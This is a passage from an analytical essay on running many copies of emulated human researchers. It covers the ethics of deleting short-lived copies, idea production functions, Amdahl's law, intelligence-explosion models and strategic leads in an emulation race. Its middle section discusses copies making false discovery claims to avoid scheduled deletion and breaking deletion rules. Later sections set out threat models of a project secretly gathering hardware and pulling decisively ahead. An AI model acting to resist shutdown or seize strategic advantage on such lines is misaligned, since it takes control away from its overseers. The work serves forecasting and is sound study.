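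A copy that ends after an hour's work is in a slightly different position, because its replacement starts from a state saved before that hour. Parfit describes a similar case in which the scanner leaves the original man alive on Earth but with only a few days to live. He argues that the dying man's relation to his replica still contains almost everything that matters, because their lives overlap only briefly. If they had lived apart for forty years, he says, having a replica would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival. His account therefore strongly supports ending a copy after an hour, but gives much weaker support to ending one that has spent ten years on a research problem.

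Parfit admits that his view is hardest to believe for the man who has already been scanned and is talking to his replica. Similarly, a chemist could sincerely agree to deletion before being copied, then find it much harder to accept as the copy with ten minutes left.

Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers whether a traveller survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards survival, and slightly fewer towards death. In the 2020 survey, which Bourget and Chalmers report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), 35.2 per cent chose survival and 40.1 per cent death. They warn against comparing these main results directly with those of 2009, partly because the later survey covered a much broader group.

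The 2020 survey also included a question about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to the present subject. Only 27.5 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, while 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Neither question covers the whole problem. As Shulman says, the teletransporter case concerns a person's own successor, whereas a copy facing deletion may leave behind only siblings copied from the same source.

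Someone who thinks deletion is death might still accept it. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He adds that even a person who cared only about her own successors would want them to care about each other. If she cares equally about two future copies, she does best if each cares equally about both.

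### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied on his blog in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He separates the general claim that evolution favours groups with shared values from the claim that emulations are especially suited to forming such groups.

He objects to the general claim because species and human organisations enforce shared values much more strongly on small scales than on large ones. For example, a firm has more unity of purpose than a nation. He also doubts that anyone can store a mind's values in a small, separate file and install them unchanged wherever they are needed. If values are bound up with everything else in a mind, then copies that adapt to different jobs may change their values too, and correcting this could be expensive. Even groups with identical values can coordinate badly. He concludes that if sharing values is worth the cost, organisations might become somewhat larger than today's,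 but they need not span the world.

Copying weakens part of this argument, because new copies automatically have identical values. Hanson's objection applies once they have had time to adapt, and Shulman would delete them before then. But Hanson replies that a clan that keeps returning to one saved version would innovate much less. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a copy that has adapted to it, and there may be no easy way to merge the specialized copies. This objection is serious for research, where a year's experience can be worth far more than a morning's alertness.

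Hanson also argues that genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. This argument is less convincing, because an owner could look for people who are already unusually loyal instead of altering anyone, and human minds did not evolve in a world where they could be copied.

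Hanson's main alternative is property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live, much as farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them. Hanson thinks it would take much less selection to find people who accept these terms than to find people devoted to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would cost little more. He grants that workers copied from one intensely trained emulation would coordinate a bit better because they share values.

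One reader of his post adds that it matters which values the copies share. If they all believe that the individual comes first, they are no more willing to sacrifice themselves than strangers are, despite their identical values.

### What self-sacrifice adds to a contract

Hanson also accepts mass deletion. Most emulations in his forecast are spurs, which last only a few hours before they "end or retire", as he told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Both men therefore expect owners to make the one-time gain from short-lived copies. They disagree about how much a willingness to self-sacrifice adds to contracts, reputation and ordinary clan loyalty.

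Contracts can restrain even a copy that is about to be deleted, because its clan still has future wages to lose. If one copy sabotages an experiment in its last ten minutes, the employer will expect other copies of the same state to do the same and may stop hiring them. A copy that cares even moderately about its siblings therefore has reason to behave. An owner who controls the hardware can also end the copy on time whether it agrees or not. When the work is easy to check, a copy's willingness to sacrifice itself adds little to these safeguards.

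A group's willingness to accept deletion matters more where nobody can enforce an agreement. Shulman imagines a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population in the retaliation. Individuals who want to survive would refuse to strike, but a superorganism might accept the loss as routine because it could soon replace its members. No contract would produce the same willingness. Hanson's argument is better for ordinary laboratory work, while Shulman's is strongest for conflicts that no court can settle.

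### A discovery an hour before the end

Research produces harder cases. Suppose a copy of the chemist realises why a catalyst keeps failing an hour before it is due to be deleted. The saved state that will replace it does not have this knowledge. In *Response* (Parfit 1987), a dying man's replica comforts him by promising to write the book he has planned. That promise covers only plans the man made before he and the replica separated, whereas the chemist's copy made its discovery after the replacement state was saved.

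Parfit once faced a mild version of this problem. Some sleeping pills erase the memory of the last half-hour before sleep, so anyone who solves a problem in that half-hour has to write a letter to the person who will wake up. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and did not remember writing it. The chemist's copy could also leave a letter if an hour is long enough and the idea can be put into words. Otherwise it would have to ask for more time.

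Whether the owner can believe that request depends on what the copy wants. Suppose one of 1,000 copies makes a real discovery, and 5 per cent of the others claim one because they want to go on living. The owner receives about 51 claims, of which one is true. If each takes an hour to check, checking them all takes 51 hours, which is little compared with the 12,000 hours that 1,000 copies work in a 12-hour day. But if each claim is a hunch that takes 300 hours to test, checking them all takes 15,300 hours, more than the original work. Members of a superorganism would be willing to sacrifice themselves, so they would have no selfish reason to make false claims, an advantage that a contract could not easily provide. They could still be mistaken about their hunches.

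Copies with the same aims can disagree about deletion because one of them knows something the others do not. A copy whose aims have stayed stable may want to break the rule that it be deleted on schedule, because it still wants the research to succeed, as its siblings do. The owner cannot easily tell whether the copy has learned something important or its values have started to drift.

A copy might also discover that the group's project is harmful. Suppose every copy begins the day believing that a drug is safe, starts to doubt it after 11 hours, and is deleted before it can make a convincing case. The group could repeat this for years and remain loyal. Deletion preserves the saved state's aims, including any that a longer-lived copy would have good reason to revise. A research group would therefore need some copies that live long enough to change their minds, and a way for short-lived copies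 to report doubts to someone other than their immediate supervisor.

### Creating and ending minds at will

Hanson's contracts and superorganisms also face a moral objection. *Superintelligence 18*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his view that turning off a copy is in a sense killing a person. If so, a clan that runs 1,000 one-day copies at a time kills 365,000 people a year. Bostrom also thinks that artificial minds might be much like slaves, even if not literally slaves, and that owners may select them for liking it. Hanson replies in the discussion that having a low wage is not like being a slave, and that emulations need not suffer hunger, cold or sickness. His reply addresses their living conditions but not the objection that turning them off kills them.

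Consent would help less than it seems to. One participant notes that some people would agree to almost anything happening to their copies because they do not identify with them. The original would then be consenting to harm that falls on the copy. The copy's own consent is also doubtful evidence if its owner has chosen or trained it to accept deletion, and Shulman expects groups to use training experiments to strengthen this willingness.

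Another participant suggests treating all copies of one person as a single legal unit with one set of political rights and the power to delete members it can't afford. A critic objects that a group allowed to kill its members would be hard to stop from abusing them, since it could threaten any of them with death.

Owners could pay to store copies instead of deleting them, which would make it possible to run them again. But a copy that nobody restarts may be no better off than a deleted one, so the owner would also have to set aside hardware to run it on later, which would use up some of the savings that made short lives attractive.

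## How fast research grows when researchers are multiplied

A thousand times as many researchers will make discoveries less than a thousand times as fast. They will repeat some of each other's work, and the remaining discoveries get harder as the easier ones are made. Experiments also take time, no matter how many researchers there are. Economists have an equation for duplicated work and harder discoveries, which gives a rough idea of how much copying researchers could speed up discovery if laboratories and equipment kept up with their numbers.

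### The idea production function

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995. It is an idea production function, which relates the growth of knowledge to the number of researchers and to what is already known:

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of knowledge, which economists often measure by how much an economy can produce from the same labour and equipment. S is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

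The duplication exponent, λ, accounts for researchers doing the same work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, raises it by 68 per cent if λ is 0.75, and raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5.

The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate to an eighth unless research effort rises. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. His examples include new drugs, of which American regulators approved more than 40 per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

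The best-known study of this effect is by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). Thorstad reports their result for computer chips, whose capacity doubled about every two years under Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by increasing its research effort 18-fold. Over about 21 doublings, that means each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If λ is 1, β for chips is therefore about 0.2.

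*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites the same study as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing steadily. But we can infer only the ratio of β to λ from such records. An industry that needs 18 times as much research may have run short of easy ideas, or its researchers may have duplicated more work as their numbers grew. This uncertainty matters a great deal here because copying would increase the number of researchers much faster than any industry has.

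### A thousand times the research

Suppose knowledge has been growing by 1 per cent a year, and β is 3. One day every research input rises a thousandfold, laboratories and computers included, and then stays at the new level. Setting A at 1 on that day, the equation has an exact solution:

A(t)^β = 1 + β × g × 1000^λ × t

Here g is the former growth rate and t is the number of years since the rise. If λ is 0.5, then 1000^λ is about 32, so growth at first jumps from 1 per cent a year to 32 per cent. After a year, A³ is about 1.95 and A is about 1.25. At the former rate, that increase would have taken about 22 years.

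| λ | Former years of progress in the first year | In the first ten years | In the tenth year alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 78 | 3.2 |
| 0.75 | 62 | 133 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 114 | 190 | 3.5 |

Most of the gain comes early. At λ = 0.5, the first year brings as much progress as 22 years did before, and the tenth brings as much as about three. A higher λ greatly increases progress in the first year but hardly changes the tenth, because researchers who find ideas faster also use up the easy ones faster. After about 33 years, growth is back to 1 per cent a year in every row but the first, even though there are still a thousand times as many researchers as before.

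Growth stays high only if the number of copies keeps rising. If all research inputs grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips, the equation implies that knowledge would grow steadily by about 16 per cent a year at λ = 0.5, or 24 per cent at 0.75. Laboratories and everything else that researchers use would have to multiply as fast as the chips.

The equation also has no ceiling, so it can give impossible answers. Applied to chips with λ at 0.5, the same thousandfold rise would fit about 73 years of progress at the former rate into a decade. At one doubling every two years, that would raise capacity nearly a hundred-billion-fold. A forum post about Thorstad's paper, *Summary*, notes that the best transistors are already about ten atoms across, so there is little room left to shrink them. More chip designers could still improve how transistors are arranged and used, but they could not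 be expected to produce 36 more doublings.

### Whether λ would stay the same

A constant λ implies that research can go as fast as anyone likes if enough people work on it. The economist Trammell thinks this is implausible (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of them could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

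Trammell proposes that research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing their work and combining the results. A good simulator of the factory, for example, would let many engineers test changes at once. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer in the past. If so, historical estimates of λ come from a period when there was nearly always more useful work to hand out, and they may be far too high for a group that grows a thousandfold overnight.

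Copies of one person could reach the limit sooner. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He is writing about AI systems whose instances share the same biases, and he expects that developers will eventually make them more varied than human teams. An owner of emulations would have fewer ways to vary them and would do better to scan more people.

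It is unclear how low λ might fall, and Trammell says economists have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. For copies of a single chemist, the first row of the table may be more realistic than the third.

### A small part of science or most of one field

The first emulations could not come close to increasing the world's research a thousandfold. Suppose there are about nine million researchers in the world. Five thousand copies, each doing the work of 25 average researchers, would add the equivalent of 125,000 people, or about 1.4 per cent. At λ = 0.5, the world's research would go about 0.7 per cent faster, which is too small a change for anyone to notice.

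Multiplying all research by a thousand would take about 360 million copies of the same quality. At 20,000 H100-type chips each, they would need over seven trillion chips, about 72,000 times the stock projected for the end of 2027. Even if that stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would take nearly 12 years to reach seven trillion, and emulations would have to use every chip.

If 1,000 people work in a small field, such as a particular kind of battery, the same 5,000 copies would add the equivalent of 125,000 more and multiply the field's research effort by 126. Progress would at first be about 38 times as fast at λ = 0.75, 11 times at 0.5 and 3.4 times at 0.25. On a more cautious estimate, with each copy worth six average researchers, effort would be multiplied by 31 and progress would at first be 5.6 times as fast at λ = 0.5.

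An owner who wants a visible result should therefore concentrate the copies. But a small field depends on others for instruments, materials and methods. A battery group that works 11 times as fast may soon need a better microscope from makers who still work at their old pace. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links between fields, with advances in one field helping research in others and higher economic output paying for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years. This is a reason to spread some copies across neighbouring fields, though the model is calibrated to trends in AI and assumes that automation has already succeeded.

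Counting each copy as 25 average researchers also assumes that enough average researchers can replace an outstanding one. In the equation, 5,000 outstanding chemists are equivalent to 125,000 ordinary ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this way of counting implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Extra people do not help with a task that is beyond all of them, as in the example of the ten thousand average physicists and general relativity.

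This strengthens the case for copying the best people, but only where the difficult tasks hold a field back. If a field has plenty of good ideas and too few people to test them, an outstanding chemist at the laboratory bench may contribute little more than a competent one.

### Steps that have to wait

Computer engineers have a simple rule for how much a job speeds up when they divide it among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies it to human effort. Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that cannot be divided limits the whole:

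speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the original time taken by steps that must be done one after another, and N is the number of workers. If s is 10 per cent, a thousand copies finish a project 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million copies just under ten times as fast. If s is 50 per cent, no number of copies can more than double the speed.

An emulation that runs at five times human speed can shorten a long chain of reasoning, but it can't speed up a chemical reaction. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 weeks: 60 for work that others could share, ten for reasoning that one mind has to do in order, and 30 for waiting on experiments. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would finish it in about 40 weeks. At five times human speed they would need about 32, including the same 30 weeks of waiting.

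The table applies the same calculation to four kinds of research. The divisions of time are assumptions chosen to show the differences, and real projects vary widely.

| Type of project | Shareable work, ordered reasoning and waiting (weeks) | Speed-up from 1,000 copies | Speed-up if they also run five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 60, 40, 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Software | 75, 20, 5 | 4.0 | 11 |
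| Chip design | 50, 20, 30 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| New drug | 20, 10, 70 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Mathematics gains most from speed, because mathematicians don't have to wait for anything outside their own heads. A large software project can employ more people at once, and automatic tests quickly show which changes work. Chip designers can try many variants in simulation, but they eventually have to wait months for a factory to make the chip. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse.

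These figures describe one project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law in which extra processors can solve a larger problem in the same time instead of solving the same problem sooner. A company with a thousand chemists could develop many drugs at once. Each would still take years to reach patients, but more would arrive together if the company could pay for the trials and find enough volunteers.

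Better thinking can also reduce the number of trials that fail. If one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds, and the copies choose candidates well enough to raise this to one in five, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs. That could be worth more than shortening the work before the trials.

### When thought cannot replace equipment

The thousandfold example assumed that laboratories and computers multiplied along with the researchers. But adding copies of an emulation would be much easier than building a thousand new chemistry laboratories. How much the copies achieve depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing equipment.

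Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily thought and equipment can replace each other. When σ is zero, the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Suppose thought and equipment start out equally important, and thought rises a thousandfold while equipment stays the same. A standard production function then gives these increases in effective research effort, before adjusting for duplicated work with λ.

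| σ | Rise in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 2 | 266-fold |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a fixed limit, however many researchers are added. When σ is 0.5, a million copies would at most double the original effort.

The most direct attempt to estimate σ is for AI research, where the equipment is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that would suggest that computing and researchers can replace each other.

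The first model gave a σ of 2.58. With equal weights, a thousandfold rise in thought would raise research effort about 330-fold. The second model assumed that useful experiments have to be close in size to a company's largest AI models, which keep growing. Such experiments have become more expensive over time, even though each calculation costs less. This model gave a σ of about zero, so a thousandfold rise in thought would not raise research effort without more experiments.

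So the study leaves the question open. It has only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They also used total staff numbers because they could not separate researchers from other employees.

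A chemist's equipment is probably harder to substitute for than an AI researcher's. An AI company can often learn something useful from a small, cheap version of an experiment. A chemist can sometimes calculate what a molecule will do, but eventually somebody has to make it, and a thousand copies of a chemist sharing one laboratory would spend most of their time waiting to use the equipment.

### When research increases the number of researchers

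In the examples so far, the number of copies does not depend on what the copies discover. AI research could be different because, if AI systems can do all of it, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Economists have studied this loop in more detail than any other case of multiplied researchers.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains the loop with a simple example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second and third doublings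 instead take three papers and four and a half papers, each doubling is faster than the last, and continuing the pattern makes efficiency in the example infinite eight months after the start.

Progress accelerates if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much research as the last. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the idea production function, r is λ/β. With the values used earlier for general knowledge, λ = 0.5 and β = 3, r is only about 0.17.

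AI software seems to improve much more easily than that. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises this to between 1 and 4 to allow for other kinds of improvement, then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of computers would limit how many experiments researchers could run. Within that final range, progress could either speed up or slow down.

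Even a loop that slows down could produce large gains first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in a little under a year.

A second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates the first jump in the speed of progress. Its scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It assumes that λ is 0.6 and that thought and experiments contribute equally to progress. Under these assumptions, the extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of only 2.8, and their faster thinking multiplies that by a further 5.5, making progress about 15 times as fast overall.

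On the same assumptions, a thousand emulations running at human speed would make progress about eight times as fast. Running a fixed number of copies at five times human speed would make progress 2.2 times as fast, the same gain as having almost 15 times as many copies. The first emulations might need so many chips just for memory that running them somewhat faster would take no extra hardware. An owner should therefore raise the speed before paying for more copies.

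Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. These estimates depend heavily on judgement. For example, the report assumes that AI software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching its limits. Forethought says it has little confidence in the specific numbers.

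### Whether emulations would have the same loop

Emulated researchers could start a similar loop by improving the software that runs them. If they halved the number of chips each emulation needs, the same hardware could run twice as many copies. But an emulation must still reproduce one person's brain, which limits how much they can simplify it. Cutting the requirement from 40,000 chips to 10,000, the most optimistic saving discussed earlier, would allow four times as many copies. At λ = 0.5, their research would go twice as fast as before, and the loop would then stop.

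AI developers can replace an old model with a new design. A group of emulations could do the same by working on AI instead of its own software, and its work would add to the loop Forethought describes. But this would mainly improve the AI systems, which might soon do the research more cheaply than the copies.

Tadepalli's model helps show where emulations would have an advantage. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research each unit of computing produces. Lasting acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations, and efficiency is usually the weaker of the two.

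A working emulation of a top researcher would have nearly full capability from the first day, because it could do any thinking the original could do. Its weakness would be efficiency, which Tadepalli finds more likely than capability to be the limit even for AI. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could slow both emulations and AI.

### Thorstad's doubts

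Thorstad thinks the evidence for runaway growth in machine intelligence is weak. One of his reasons is that ideas are getting harder to find. Another is that fast growth often stops. World population, for example, grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

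He also argues that AI needs progress in many areas at once, including search, computation and storage. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper compares this to liquid leaving a bottle, which flows only as fast as the neck allows. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck more precisely with a program whose two necessary parts cost $50 each to run. If researchers make one part a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls from $100 to about $50 and then barely moves until somebody improves the other part. They expect such bottlenecks to make AI progress come in spurts.

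Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about bottlenecks for AI, whose range of tasks has been growing. It is a weaker answer for a group of copied chip designers, who can do every task in their own field on the first day but would have to retrain for any other.

Thorstad's arguments are strongest against growth that keeps accelerating until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. Copying researchers could matter a great deal without such growth. Twenty-two years of progress in one year, followed by a long slowdown, is consistent with everything he says about ideas getting harder to find. The bottlenecks he describes are a bigger problem for copying, because they could prevent even that first year of rapid progress.

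### What automated research has achieved so far

In one of the most recent attempts to measure the loop, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research. They measure capability with an index published by Epoch AI. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The threshold is reached when the product of three numbers exceeds 1. They estimate that software improves in proportion to research effort, so the first number is 1. They estimate the second, the response of capability to better software, at 6.5. The third, the response of research to capability, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They roughly estimate that it has been about 0.09 since coding agents appeared, which makes the product only about 0.6. They say it seems to be rising, and they do not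 rule out reaching the threshold soon.

Much of the evidence comes from what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. Technical workers in one survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic has reported about a fourfold gain for one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite another report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They consider the size of these gains hard to interpret.

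Amdahl's law helps explain why eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much progress. If coding took 30 per cent of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.4 times as fast. The researcher would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and work out what the results mean.

Companies are also running far more AI workers than before. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. It is too early to tell how much this has sped up research. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts a smaller benefit than might be expected from the numbers, because using more agents on a problem brings more loss and repetition. It predicts that progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

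This is useful evidence about what happens when workers multiply without a matching increase in other inputs, but much weaker evidence about copied scientists, because today's agents have very uneven abilities. According to Cunningham and colleagues, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, yet often fail at complex debugging. Other studies they cite find that the agents have weaknesses in choosing ideas and carrying them out. A copied scientist would have the judgement that made the original successful and could remember what had failed last month.

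The agents' great advantage is that they need much less hardware. Each runs on 16 chips, so the hardware for one emulation could run 1,250 agents. If agents can do every part of the research, even slowly, an emulation would have to be worth more than 1,250 of them to justify its chips. But if they cannot do some essential part, such as recognising which of a hundred projects deserves the next five years, adding more agents will not get it done, and a few copies of someone who can do it might be worth the hardware.

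## From research output to strategic power

Strategic capability is the power to win contests against other organised groups, such as companies in a market or states in a war. It is relative, so if copying doubled every country's research at once, none would gain on the others even though all would know more.

Research gives an owner strategic capability only if the owner is ahead of its rivals, can keep them from learning its results, and can turn those results into working products in quantity. A thousand copies of a chemist might invent a much better battery for submarines, but the owner would gain little if a spy took the recipe abroad within a month or if the factory took six years to build.

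### A lead of about a year

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how far ahead the first emulation project would be. ("Foom" is slang for sudden, runaway growth in ability.) Hanson opened the exchange with *Emulations Go Foom*, in which he expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from their failures. When one project finally had a sane and cooperative emulation, the news would bring its competitors enormous investment. Hanson could not think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he did not see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

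The leader would spend that year making its emulation cheaper, mostly through many small improvements. Then someone would start selling emulations, because the revenue would be hard to resist even if sales led to leaks. The first project to build an emulation might not be the first to sell one or to reach very low costs. Hanson thought a leading country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, which would still be far short of world government.

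Hanson based this on how innovations have spread. Humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy human inventions, whereas early farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He also described the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. According to Hanson, useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

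Engelbart's example applies less well to emulations, because he could not expand his team to thousands of people. An emulation project with enough hardware could do so by copying its engineers, though the copies would be less varied than thousands of different people.

### Engineers who improve their own emulation

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman describes a billion-dollar project that might employ thousands of people of very uneven ability. Once running an emulation costs less than employing a skilled worker, the project can copy its best engineers, who already know how its design works. Hardware, rather than the supply of experts, then limits progress, and better software starts the same kind of feedback loop as in automated AI research.

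His model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years spent on improving the emulation. The hardware is h, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on s. Then

growth rate of s = h × e(s)

According to the equation, ten times the hardware would make progress ten times as fast, so a gain that would have taken ten months would take one. If progress was going to slow as ideas ran out, it would still do so, but sooner. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, progress would be only about three times as fast. This is a milder claim than Shulman's, which was that too little hardware would slow progress to a crawl, while ten times more could set off an explosion.

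We can also use the equation to calculate the value of a head start. Suppose a rival reaches the leader's starting point 12 months later and neither learns anything from the other. With equal hardware, the rival stays 12 months behind. With twice as much, it catches up 24 months after the leader started, and with ten times as much, it catches up just over 13 months after the leader started. A small firm that invented emulation could therefore quickly lose its lead to a company with far more chips.

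Even a lasting 12-month lead matters only if a lot happens in that time. The table shows how many copies the leader could run for each copy its rival could run on the same hardware, if efficiency kept doubling at a steady rate. The last column covers the case where leaks let the rival use everything the leader knew three months earlier.

| Time for efficiency to double | Leader's advantage with a 12-month lead | Leader's advantage if secrets last three months |
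|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 8-fold |

The higher figures require a lot of room for improvement. Hanson expected savings of several orders of magnitude to be easy to find at first, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find them without understanding how the emulated brain works. The savings estimated earlier total about a hundredfold at most, and engineers could work out many of them before the first emulation exists. To get 4,096 times ahead, the copies would probably need to invent something other than better emulation software, such as better AI.

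### Whether cheap engineers are an advantage

Hanson replied that Shulman had confused wealth with a competitive advantage. If a project can run an emulated engineer for $20 an hour and rent her out for $200, it gives up $200 for every hour it keeps her for its own research, so her work costs the project as much as it would cost anyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the project still gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail".

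The cost to the project of using a copy itself depends on how much hardware it can get. If it can run only 1,000 copies, each one it keeps costs it $200 an hour in lost rent. But if it can hire more hardware at $20 an hour, it can rent out as many copies as customers want and still run another for itself at $20 an hour. A rival without emulations still pays $200 an hour to rent a copy. The economist James Miller, who also took part, pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. That may be true, but the rival would have to borrow ten dollars for each dollar the leader spent.

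The first copies might be expensive. At 20,000 chips each, every copy would cost about $40,000 an hour, and rivals could catch up while the leader brought the cost down. Shulman's process begins at once only if a hardware overhang has made emulations cheap by the time they work. Hanson accepts this possibility in *Total Tech Wars*, where he writes that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in brain modelling when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages. This concession is important because slow progress in neuroscience could easily produce that situation.

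### Secret projects and national ones

Shulman suggested ways for a company to pay for hardware without attracting attention. Its emulations could produce music, games and books for an existing firm to sell online, or the company could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with access to server farms. Neither plan looks promising for the first emulations. If human-level AI arrives before them, it will already be producing such works cheaply. A thousand copies would need 20 million chips, more than the world had at the end of 2025, and nobody could rent that many unnoticed.

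Shulman himself thought it absurd to expect governments to leave such a company alone. Emulations could push wages below what people need to live on and upset the military balance, so he expected any American or Chinese president who understood this to nationalise the firm. Hanson replied that emulation would displace competitors by lowering costs, as many technologies have, unlike nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. Shulman has the better case. Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips, and emulations would affect far more jobs and armies than those chips do today.

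A government could give its project a large share of the country's computers at once, but it would also alarm other governments. Miller thought the first emulation might be slow and very expensive but convince everyone that cheap ones were coming. States would then spend trillions to catch up. He feared a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both prefer to go slowly, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did.

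Hanson warned that a race like this can be self-fulfilling. If each side believes that the other wants total victory, neither will trade or share, and both will put everything into winning. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on the technology. An agreement to share discoveries can stop anyone from pulling far ahead when a lead compounds moderately, but if one more discovery is enough to take over the world, whoever makes it can leave the agreement. Sharing could work well if the efficiency of emulations doubles only once or twice a year, but if it doubles every month, a participant that held back a few months of results could become dangerously strong.

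### What the Manhattan Project did with its talent

Shulman had in mind a national "Manhattan Project", named after the American effort to build the atomic bomb. The original project brought together many of the best physicists of the time and gave them nearly everything they asked for, so it is a useful test of how far concentrated human talent can go.

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. In December, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The project tested a bomb 31 months later, in July 1945, which is very fast for a new technology.

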